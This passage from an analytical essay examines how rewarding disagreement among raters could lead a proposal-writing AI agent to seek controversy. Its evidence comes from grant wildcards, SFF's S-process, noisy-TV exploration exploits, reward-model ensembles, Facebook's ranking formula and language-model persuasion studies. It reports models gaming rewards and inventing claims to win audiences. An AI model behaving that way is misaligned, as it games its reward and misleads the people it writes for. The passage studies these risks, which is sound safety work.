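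The usual argument for golden tickets is that one bad review does too much damage. Carson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a single negative review cut a proposal's chances from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviewers rated it highly. Among their own participants, however, replacing a middling score with the worst one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best one helped. The damage may come less from a fear of bad reviews than from tight budgets, under which even a small drop in the average score can keep a proposal from being funded.

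Feliciani warns that evaluating wildcards will take many years, because so few projects win only through a wildcard. A rough calculation supports this. Villum's 21 reviewers can cast at most 21 wildcards in a round. Suppose that half of these wildcards change the outcome, that ordinary grants lead to something important 15% of the time, and that projects funded only through a wildcard do so 30% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, detecting even that doubling would take about 120 wildcard projects and as many ordinary ones. With one round a year, funding that many wildcard projects would take more than a decade, plus however long the research takes.

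Feliciani suggests judging a scheme's success by whether reviewers use their wildcards and value having them, whether the money goes to projects that would otherwise not have been funded, and whether those projects have the qualities the funder wanted, such as an applicant from a disadvantaged group. A scheme could meet all of these criteria and still fund research that produced nothing useful. He also suggests asking reviewers to justify each wildcard, including why they expected the panel to reject the proposal and why it deserves funding anyway. Reviewers who liked only the proposal's bold opening would struggle to answer the second question.

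### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants on behalf of the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and much of the money goes to AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recommended organisations by what they do and puts the AI share of that year's money at about 86%. The expected total was $34.92 million, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). For 2026, SFF expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, with recommendations due throughout the autumn.

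The fund calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process. Each evaluator, called a recommender, estimates how much good the next dollar would do for every applicant at each level of funding. An algorithm then goes round the recommenders, distributing money on each turn according to that recommender's estimates (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

Suppose three recommenders each direct $300,000, in slices of $10,000. One thinks the first $200,000 given to a certain project would do more good than anything else on the list, and the other two think the project is worthless. The algorithm puts her first twenty slices, the full $200,000, into it. The other two can decline to add money, but their low opinion of the project doesn't reduce its funding. A project that all three rank fifth gets money only after the projects they prefer.

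The Survival and Flourishing Fund says in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) that the process generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that every recommender is excited to fund. Larks likewise writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that if one evaluator really likes an application, it will get money even if the others dislike it, unless they can change that evaluator's mind.

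The 2024 results look as one would expect. That round had three tracks, with six recommenders on the main one and three on each of the others. Of the 80 organisations on the published list, 36 received their whole recommendation from a single track. Every track had several recommenders, so more than one person may have backed each of these organisations. The other recommenders didn't necessarily dislike them, because a recommender has less reason to support a project that already has enough money.

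An applicant who learned the rule would look for one sympathetic recommender and would gain nothing by antagonizing the others. Finding one is easier at the Survival and Flourishing Fund than at Villum, because many of the fund's recommenders agree to make their names public after a round. Three of those named in 2024 served again in 2025, on the same tracks, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The applicant would also want to look capable of spending a lot of money well, since the estimated value of each additional dollar would then fall more slowly, keeping the project near the top of a recommender's list for longer.

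The process has several checks. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates before the fund distributes any money. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, and in 2024 he could also adjust the final amounts. A recommender who objects to a grant can publicly disown it, and the fund then marks the grant with an asterisk. In the 2024 list, only the Charter Cities Institute had asterisks. It had two, but still received a recommendation of $119,000, all from one track.

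In 2024 the fund also added a simulated recommender, whose estimates are the average of the other recommenders'. It gives some money to projects that have broad support but might be nobody's favourite. It directed only $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended that round, about 9%, so it adds to the enthusiasts' choices but does not limit them.

### How applicants choose their questions

Besides changing how a proposal reads, applicants can respond to a rule by proposing to study something else, and this needn't involve any dishonesty. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it*, model this choice mathematically. In their model, reviewers value an experiment by how much they expect it to change beliefs. They multiply the chance of each possible result by the value of the change in belief it would cause, then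 add up the products.

The answer depends on whose beliefs they consider. Gross and Bergstrom imagine an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. 70% of researchers in the field are almost certain there isn't, and 30% are just as certain there is. The result is worth 1 to a researcher it proves wrong and 0 to one it proves right.

If reviewers consider only what they would learn themselves, the proposal is worth nothing, because every one of them expects to be proved right. If they consider what the whole field would learn, the sceptics expect 30% of their colleagues to change their minds and value it at 0.3. The believers expect 70% to do so and value it at 0.7. The average value is then

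0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

In a simulation by Gross and Bergstrom, each researcher had 15 candidate questions and proposed the one reviewers would value most. When reviewers judged questions by what they themselves would learn, researchers avoided disputes and proposed questions that nearly everyone already regarded as a toss-up. When reviewers instead considered what the field would learn, researchers proposed to settle controversies between two camps of roughly equal weight, provided that neither camp was too sure of itself. The researchers' own opinions made no difference to what they proposed in either case.

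Gross and Bergstrom don't consider a reward for spread, but one is easy to add to the Mars example. If the field were split 50–50, both camps would value the experiment at 0.5, so the average would be 0.5 and the standard deviation zero. With the 70–30 split, the average is 0.42 and the standard deviation about 0.18. A variance bonus with λ = 0.5 raises the score for the 70–30 split to 0.51, while the 50–50 split stays at 0.50. At λ = 1, the scores are 0.60 and 0.50. The bonus would therefore steer applicants away from the most evenly divided field, even though reviewers on average expect more from settling that dispute. Linton's argument has the same gap, because the spread of the scores doesn't measure how divided the field is.

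Gross and Bergstrom recommend that grant reviewers meet as a panel, because discussion shows them where the field disagrees and which proposals could resolve those disagreements. Villum's reviewers never meet, which keeps their judgements independent but means they have to guess where the field disagrees.

Gross and Bergstrom's model is a theory of what applicants have reason to do, and they don't test it on real applications. They assume that reviewers weigh evidence rationally and that the questions applicants choose among are about equally important. Real questions differ greatly in importance, and a researcher may care about one too much to swap it for another that is more likely to be funded.

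### From human applicants to an agent

No published study appears to show that applicants to any of these schemes have sought controversy. The best documented gaming is by reviewers. Carson and colleagues note that the NIH has worked to discourage strategic scoring that splits the scores into two clusters, and that its changes have made such splits rarer. Villum relies partly on goodwill, saying "we trust that researchers will not try to 'game' the process". Nobody seems to have checked whether applicants have changed how they write, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that they haven't.

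Even if a careful study found that people rarely game these rules, that would be weak evidence about how an agent behaves in training. A researcher who wins a grant with an inflated proposal then has to do the research under their own name, among colleagues who will judge the result. Villum hides applicants' names from its reviewers, but its staff see the CVs before the board decides. An agent has no career to protect, and if its reward comes only from the scores on the proposal, a disappointing project doesn't lower that reward.

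People also apply too rarely to learn much from the results. Suppose a provocative opening adds half a point to the final score on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across proposals. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 250 proposals with such an opening and 250 without to tell the effect from luck, and a researcher who applies once a year would need 500 years to submit that many. Researchers share experience with colleagues and university grant offices, so a whole field might work it out sooner, but fashions and reviewers would change in the meantime.

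An agent that submits thousands of proposals passes that number early in its training. People have one advantage, which is that they can read the rules of a call and plan around them before writing, whereas an agent that hasn't seen the formula has to learn by trial and error. Over a handful of applications, a shrewd person might well be better at gaming the scheme.

Volume also affects the choice of question. Gross and Bergstrom's simulated researchers each picked the best of 15 questions, so their proposals were scattered around the ideal one for the rule in force. The model also gives the ideal for a researcher who could search an unlimited supply of questions. An agent that can keep generating and discarding candidates is much closer to that researcher, so any flaw in the rule will affect its choices more. Villum had to start drawing lots because too many people were applying, even though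 they were still writing their proposals themselves.

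## Exploring agents rewarded for disagreement among models

An agent in a maze may wander for a long time before it finds anything that earns a reward. Designers often add a second reward for going where the agent can't yet predict what will happen. Some of these exploration rewards are the closest technical precedent for the variance bonus because they measure disagreement, though among prediction models rather than people.

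### The noisy television

The simplest exploration reward is for surprise. A model predicts what the agent will observe after its next action, the agent earns a reward equal to the model's error, and the model then learns from what happened. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, f is the model's prediction, and φ(x′) is a compressed description of the next observation. The model soon learns to predict familiar places, so the agent stops getting reward there and moves on. Burda and colleagues tested this in 54 environments, mostly Atari video games. With no other reward, one version of the agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games.

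The method fails when something stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it. The standard example is a television that shows a random picture whenever the agent changes the channel. The model can't learn to predict the next picture, so its error stays high and the agent can get more reward by changing channels than by exploring. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this behaviour as reward hacking. The problem goes back to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021).

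Burda and colleagues didn't see the problem in their games, so they tested for it in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only that reward never found the goal, while agents that also earned the prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough.

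*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a worse failure in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells are predictable, and the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for prediction error still had an average error of 7.1 on the predictable cells. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 7.07 on the random cells, so the agent's model had learned almost nothing about the predictable ones.

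Burda and colleagues point out that even without true randomness, a model will keep making errors if it is too weak to learn a pattern or can't observe everything that matters.

### Five predictors instead of one

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, proposed a remedy that uses several models:

1. Start five prediction models from different random settings.
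2. Have each model predict what the agent will observe after its next action.
3. Reward the agent with the variance between the five predictions.
4. Record what the agent actually observes.
5. Train each model on its own random sample of the records, so that the five don't become identical too soon.
6. Repeat with the updated models.

The reward is

r = (1/k) × (‖f₁ − f̄‖² + … + ‖fₖ − f̄‖²),

where fᵢ is the prediction of model i, f̄ is the average prediction and k is the number of models. This is the variance of a panel's scores, with models in place of raters. The actual outcome doesn't appear in the formula and affects the reward only through what the models learn from it.

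In a part of the maze that the agent has rarely visited, the models have little data and their predictions differ, so the reward is high. With more data, they all learn the same pattern and the reward fades. The television has no pattern to learn, but the prediction with the smallest error is the average picture, which all five models gradually learn.

Suppose the television's brightness is equally likely to be 0 or 10, so the average is 5. The predictions below are invented, but they are about as far apart as one would expect after that many channel changes.

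| Channel changes seen | Five predictions | Reward for prediction error (average of the five models) | Reward for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 25.02 | 0.02 |

The picture is always 5 away from the best possible prediction, so the average squared error never falls below 25. But the disagreement among the models falls by a factor of 100.

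*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that would remain even with infinite data. In the table, the 25 is aleatoric and the rest is epistemic. The disagreement reward contains only the epistemic part.

Pathak and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, the disagreement reward was almost zero for both digits, but the prediction-error reward remained higher for 1s. In the maze, the two methods performed similarly without the television, but the disagreement method did better with it.

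Later tests have been less favourable. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries the television with it and can watch at any time. Of the methods compared, which included disagreement, only the paper's own beat an agent with no exploration reward, scoring 0.9 against 0.85. Hou and colleagues argue that agents using uncertainty-based methods eventually stop watching the television, but waste a lot of data first. Their method rewards the agent for how much the model's error has fallen since its last update, which is zero on pure noise.

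### Raters who never see the outcome

The five models converge because they learn from the same outcomes. Expert raters, however, score a proposal before anyone has carried it out, and if nobody ever does, they have no outcome to learn from. Even a clear result may leave the raters divided if they disagree about which risks matter most.

Suppose four raters always score a certain kind of proposal 9, 9, 2 and 2, and five reward models learn to predict those scores perfectly. The models' predictions are then identical, so the disagreement between them is zero and Pathak's reward disappears. The variance bonus remains in full, because every model still predicts that the raters' scores will differ.

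*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models to predict a mean and a standard deviation from data on which human annotators disagreed. This standard deviation differs from the one between several reward models, which *RewardUQ* (2026) uses to estimate reducible uncertainty. A designer who confused the two could expect a bonus to fade but build one that never does.

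The comparison with the television is also inexact because fixed opinions, unlike random pictures, are predictable. This probably makes opinions easier to exploit, since an agent that has found one topic that divides its raters can return to it and reliably divide them again. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies features that traditional designs for computational curiosity share, including a predictor that keeps learning from current experience and a reward for the resulting improvement, but a panel with settled views provides neither of these.

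Rater disagreement would behave like the predictors' disagreement if it came from differences in evidence and new evidence soon arrived. Suppose four raters disagree about whether a training method that prevents deception in a small model would also work in a larger one. Two have mostly seen such methods succeed and two have mostly seen them fail, much like models trained on different samples. If all four then see the result of an experiment that tests the method on a larger model, their scores for the next proposal on the subject should move closer together. The bonus would have led the agent to a useful question, and it would shrink once the question was answered.

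The raters would behave more like the television if they scored carelessly, disagreed about values or never learned how the research turned out. Ambiguous wording is the closest match, because the agent chooses its own wording. Pathak and colleagues note that an earlier remedy could handle noise from the surroundings but failed when the agent caused the noise itself, as with a television that has a remote control.

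Even a dispute that an experiment could resolve keeps producing the same bonus until the results arrive, and an agent might write thousands of proposals before the first experiment is finished. In much conceptual alignment research, no experiment would settle the dispute.

Even with faster feedback, the disputes might not be important. *BAMDP Shaping* describes how an agent that can resist a television with a few preset pictures could still get stuck watching one that never runs out of new pictures. Similarly, a research agent could keep finding new disputes that its raters can settle but that nobody needs settled.

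### Disagreement between reward models as a bonus

Liang and colleagues' bonus for disagreement between reward models raised simulated robots' success rates on several tasks. After the scripted teacher had compared 10,000 pairs of clips, the success rate on a task that required sweeping an object into place was 100% with the bonus and 80% without it. On a button-pressing task with 20,000 comparisons, it was 64% with the bonus and 46% without it. These are averages over five runs that varied a lot, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

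The weight on the standard deviation started at 0.05 and shrank throughout training. In the worked example with five raters, the contested proposal needed a λ of about 0.35 to come first, seven times that starting weight. The bonus's success in training is therefore weak evidence that a large, permanent bonus would work.

Newer work has kept the bonus but added controls. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* resets its reward models during training, because otherwise they come to agree and the agent loses its incentive to explore. Opposed experts would create the reverse problem, because they would keep disagreeing and the agent would keep its incentive to explore. *UBP2* (2026) counts only reducible uncertainty in its reward model, and stops exploring this way once it has used up its comparison budget and the uncertainty has fallen.

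Exploration bonuses for language models work less predictably. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for writing text to which it assigns low probability, but caps this bonus at a fraction of the main reward because the model might otherwise write improbable text that is wrong. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that several earlier bonuses can push a model back towards what it was already likely to write, which is the opposite of their intended effect.

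### The same disagreement as a penalty

Coste and colleagues subtract disagreement from the reward as a penalty, instead of adding it. When they trained a language model on the plain average of five reward models, the variance between the five almost tripled during training, even though nothing rewarded it. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the variance started much higher and still grew by a factor of about 2.5, whereas with the penalty it rose about 20%. The language model trained without the penalty had apparently moved towards responses that at least one reward model overrated.

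Liang's reward models kept receiving new feedback, while Coste's received none after their initial training. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) give this difference as the reason for turning the bonus into a penalty. An unfamiliar situation is worth visiting if the agent can learn from it, but a high score for an unfamiliar answer is suspect if nobody will check it. They had a language model write up to 512 answers per school maths problem and picked the one a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% as the number of answers grew. When they subtracted a prediction error from the score, similar to the one Burda and colleagues had added, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%.

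Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for both approaches:

R = ±β ln E[e^(±r/β)].

Here r is a possible value of the true reward, E is the average over all possible values, and β is a positive number. With minus signs, the formula gives the minimum and, approximately, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With plus signs, the same algebra gives the maximum, which is the champion rule, and, approximately, the mean plus a multiple of the variance.

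If a designer treats four raters' scores as the possible values and sets β to 2, scores of 9, 9, 2 and 2 give a reward of 7.67 with plus signs and 3.33 with minus signs. Four scores of 6 give a reward of 6 in both cases, so the proposal that divides the raters wins with plus signs and loses with minus signs.

A panel that never sees outcomes resembles Coste's reward models, so penalising disagreement seems reasonable, though the formula treats the scores as guesses about one true reward, and experts with different values may not be guessing about the same thing. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* lowers the reward both when its models disagree and when human annotators do. It reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking on decision-making and simulated robot tasks. A similar rule for research proposals would discourage controversy-seeking, but it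 would also lower the reward for sound proposals that experts disagree about.

Penalties for disagreement have limits even when used for their intended purpose of reducing reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that cautious training on fixed data can make reward hacking worse once a model starts learning from new feedback. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of combining five reward models, including the mean minus the standard deviation. Summaries chosen using the plain mean of five separately pretrained models beat the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. Subtracting the standard deviation made little further difference.

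The five reward models also shared some errors. After training, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data, and summaries doubled in length. All five models scored these changes higher, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Experts who share an assumption could likewise all be wrong, and neither a bonus nor a penalty for disagreement would reveal the error.

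## Audience reactions as a reward: Facebook and simulated voters

People who post on social media for a living resemble an agent in training more than grant applicants do. They can publish several times a day and soon see how each post did, while grant applicants apply too rarely to learn much about a scoring formula. Facebook changed its formula for ranking posts in 2017 and 2018, and its internal documents describe how publishers and politicians responded. More recently, researchers have trained language models on the reactions of simulated voters and social media users.

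### What Facebook's formula counted

Facebook sorts the posts in each user's News Feed by a score that depends partly on how people are likely to react. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that in 2017 the company began to count each of five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as five likes. The company reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like and so indicates a stronger feeling.

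In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced an overhaul to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the internal point system. A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

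Without the multipliers, a post's score is roughly

S = L + 5E + 30C,

where L is the number of likes, E the number of emoji reactions and plain reshares, and C the number of significant comments and reshares. Every term is positive, so people who hate a post raise its score by reacting to it. Suppose a recipe gets 100 likes and nothing else, for a score of 100. An attack on a political party gets ten likes, ten angry reactions and ten comments, half of them from people who object. Its score is 10 + 50 + 300 = 360, and each objector who comments adds as much as thirty people who press "like".

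With five raters, a lower score can raise the reward under the variance bonus only if λ is above 0.5. Facebook's formula had no such threshold, so the variance bonus is milder.

The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a Facebook employee who warned early on of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". According to Merrill and Oremus, the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news.

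The angry emoji may have mattered less than the headlines suggested. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Washington Post focused on anger when all five emojis had the same extra weight. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". A 2020 Facebook document gives weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At five points per emoji, anger would account for less than 2% of the points from those three buttons.

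But an average over all posts doesn't show how much an individual post could gain by causing outrage, and outrage also produces comments. If angry reactions had had a weight of zero in the example above, the attack would still have scored 310.

### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best. Hagey and Horwitz report that one BuzzFeed list, about things that white people say, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of that year, so he also had a commercial reason to blame Facebook's formula.

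Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but ultimately "you use what works". Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Shifting a policy position is like changing the research question in an application to suit the reviewers, which is a bigger change than adding a provocative opening.

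Some teams looked for gentler methods. Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the Polish left-wing party Razem: "Facebook wants blood". Her team tried short videos and posting in groups, with limited success. An agent in training would search in the same way, but it would use whatever worked without reluctance.

These are self-reports, and parties that attack their opponents may find it convenient to blame Facebook. There was also no comparison group. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but those months followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which would probably have made people angrier anyway. Even so, a publisher and parties in several countries described much the same adaptation, and Facebook's own researchers took their accounts seriously.

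The Facebook case therefore supports one step of the argument about controversy-seeking, which is that producers who get frequent feedback will make provocative content if hostile reactions raise their reward, even when the designers wanted something else. It is weaker evidence about rewards for disagreement, because the formula rewarded strong reactions whether or not they conflicted, so a wedding announcement with fifty warm comments scored as well as a political post with fifty furious ones.

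### Removing the reward for anger

Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the weight of the anger reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

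That is encouraging, but the article gives no figures for the improvement, and Facebook adjusted other signals in the same round. For example, it stopped counting comments that contained only a full stop. Each had counted as 15 likes, and people used them to push posts up the feed. This change may account for some of the improvement.

The correction came about three years after the first warning. Facebook dropped, at the last minute, a 2019 proposal to give the emojis different weights worldwide. In April 2020, according to a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to testing a related change to how the formula treated long chains of reshares, but would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions". The formula was designed to raise that measure, so a fix that removed points earned through outrage could lower the measure and be rejected for that reason.

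Facebook also tried penalties, and some had almost no effect. It could halve the score of a post that its systems judged harmful, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and those could still top the feed after being halved. By contrast, with a variance bonus on a ten-point scale and λ = 0.5, the reward can't exceed about 10.5 however the raters split, so deducting a point or two for provocation would matter.

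### What Twitter promoted and what its users wanted

Facebook's documents describe how producers changed but don't separate that change from the effect of the ranking itself. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of ranking on Twitter, now X. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected both the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

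The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations of the chronological tweets. Tweets picked by the ranking expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the ranking's selection, users felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17).

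Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranking's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. The ranking predicted users' reactions well, but on politics this led it to select tweets they said they wanted less.

One explanation, based partly on simulations, is that people with more extreme views react more actively, so they contribute more than their share to a post's popularity (*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, 2025). The champion rule has a similar bias.

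Expert raters have one advantage over Twitter's users. They give a considered score, which is closer to an answer in the survey than to an impulsive reply. Milli and colleagues tested the effect of using such answers to select tweets. For each user, they picked the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user said they most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

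Relying on readers' considered judgement therefore removed some provocation but kept the kind that flattered them. A rater might similarly give a 10 to a proposal that attacks a rival school of thought. In the audit, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets worked better, greatly reducing hostility without showing people more from their own side. Twitter's Community Notes goes further by rewarding agreement across camps.

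The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covers only one moment. It also can't detect whether people had learned to write angrier tweets. If they had, those tweets would appear in the chronological selection too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's total effect.

### Training language models to win an audience

Several projects, including *RLNVR* (2025), use audience reactions to train a language model directly. *RLNVR* warns that a model trained only on engagement may learn to write sensational or controversial posts. El and Zou (2025) tested a similar concern with simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to competition that rewards success at the expense of other values.

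They set up three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news. Each had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the election task, an item was a real candidate's biography, and the model had to turn it into a short speech. In the social media task, it turned a news article into a post. The instructions told the model to stay faithful to the source. Training then worked as follows:

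1. The model writes two versions of the speech or post, with some private reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated people read both, comment on them and choose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini plays all twenty, each with a different short biography.
3. In the simpler method, called rejection fine-tuning, the model trains on the version that the majority chose, together with the reasoning that led to it.
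4. In the second method, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the twenty readers' comments.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of head-to-head choices each model won against its untrained version, and how often GPT-4o, a larger model, flagged a speech or post for harmful content.

| Model and training | Election win rate | Speeches with unsourced numbers | Populist speeches | Social media win rate | Posts with unsourced numbers |
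|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 50% | 5.7% | 26.7% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, majority's choice | 52.4% | 7.0% | 30.0% | 55.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% | 57.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama, untrained | 50% | 5.1% | 23.0% | 50% | 7.8% |
| Llama, majority's choice | 54.2% | 6.4% | 24.5% | 52.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 6.4% | 25.0% | 52.4% | 5.5% |

The abstract reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. Llama with text feedback gained the 4.9 points. The increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen trained on the majority's choice, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose 26.2% and its populist rhetoric 8.5%, so its gain in vote share also came with more of both.

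On social media, Qwen with text feedback gained 7.5% in engagement, while its disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama also became more popular, but its disinformation fell by 28.9%, so becoming more popular with this audience didn't require more disinformation.

"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what GPT-4o checked, which was whether a text contained a number or quantitative claim missing from its source. This check would flag a true statistic taken from elsewhere but miss a lie that contained no numbers. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The populism test looked for charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which are common in ordinary campaigning.

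### How far the election result goes

The 22.3% rise in election disinformation amounts to about 13 extra speeches in 1,024. If the two sets of speeches were independent samples, chance could easily produce a difference that large. But the rate rose for both models under both methods, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The models again learned to win. Populist rhetoric rose in all four cases, by 19.3% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. Unsafe encouragement on social media, which had risen by 22.1% with the first audience, fell by 5.7%. The populism result is therefore the most dependable of these, and also the closest to controversy-seeking. Before training, a typical speech praised a candidate as a defender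 of the Constitution. After training, it described the candidate as opposing the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution.

The reward in this experiment did not favour dividing the audience, since a speech that won by 11 votes to 9 trained the model in the same way as one that won by 20 to 0. Populist language presumably spread because it won over more simulated voters than it lost. Its spread supports the claim that training on approval can make a model more provocative without anyone asking for it. The experiment can't show whether a reward for disagreement would have a stronger effect.

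Real people took part in only one test of the trained models, which covered sales but not elections or social media. They preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the model had learned to appeal to people, not just to GPT-4o mini, but it doesn't show that people liked the misleading descriptions in particular. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise invented facts. Expert raters are even more likely to catch a false claim about published work, but less able to catch an exaggerated forecast about an experiment nobody has run.

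### A harder audience and a stronger effect

No direct replication of El and Zou's experiment appears to have been published by October 2026. The closest follow-up is by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey, with another language model as the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which made inventions easier to identify than in an open-ended speech. After three rounds of argument, the reward was

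r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's initial and final probabilities of convicting, and f is a small reward for using the right format.

Training the smaller model against a juror whose belief started at 10% increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The juror's scepticism apparently made fabrication more common, since nearly every case contained false information after this training, compared with 73% after training against a juror who started at 50%.

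For research proposals, this is partly a warning about rewarding the plain mean rating, which always gives an agent a reason to win over its harshest critic. The champion rule and a large variance bonus often give no such reason, so an agent trained on either might lie less to sceptics and write more for its admirers.

Wei and colleagues also found that misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the persuasion methods associated with the largest shifts in belief, as was logical argument. Because the reward did not distinguish between these methods, training could reinforce whichever worked and was easiest to find. This fits the earlier argument that an agent may turn to empty disagreement because it takes less effort than insight.

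### When the judge is also a model

Both experiments depend on the preferences of the models that played the audience. *Polarization by Default* (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to choose social media posts and found that all the models favoured more polarized posts. This preference was second strongest when the prompt was neutral. If GPT-4o mini shares it, some of the populism in El and Zou's speeches may reflect that model's preferences as judge more than anything about voters.

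The simulated voters weren't a sample of any electorate. The example biographies El and Zou print belong to film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the same model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so any blind spot it had would have affected both the reward and the measurement of harm.

A direct test of controversy-seeking could reuse most of El and Zou's design. The simulated readers would have to score each text separately, because a choice between two texts produces the same level of disagreement for both. One copy of the model could then be trained on the mean score, another with a bonus for variance, and a third on the top score. All the original runs and their evaluations took about 75 hours on a single graphics processor, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle.

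## Research-idea generators trained on judges' scores

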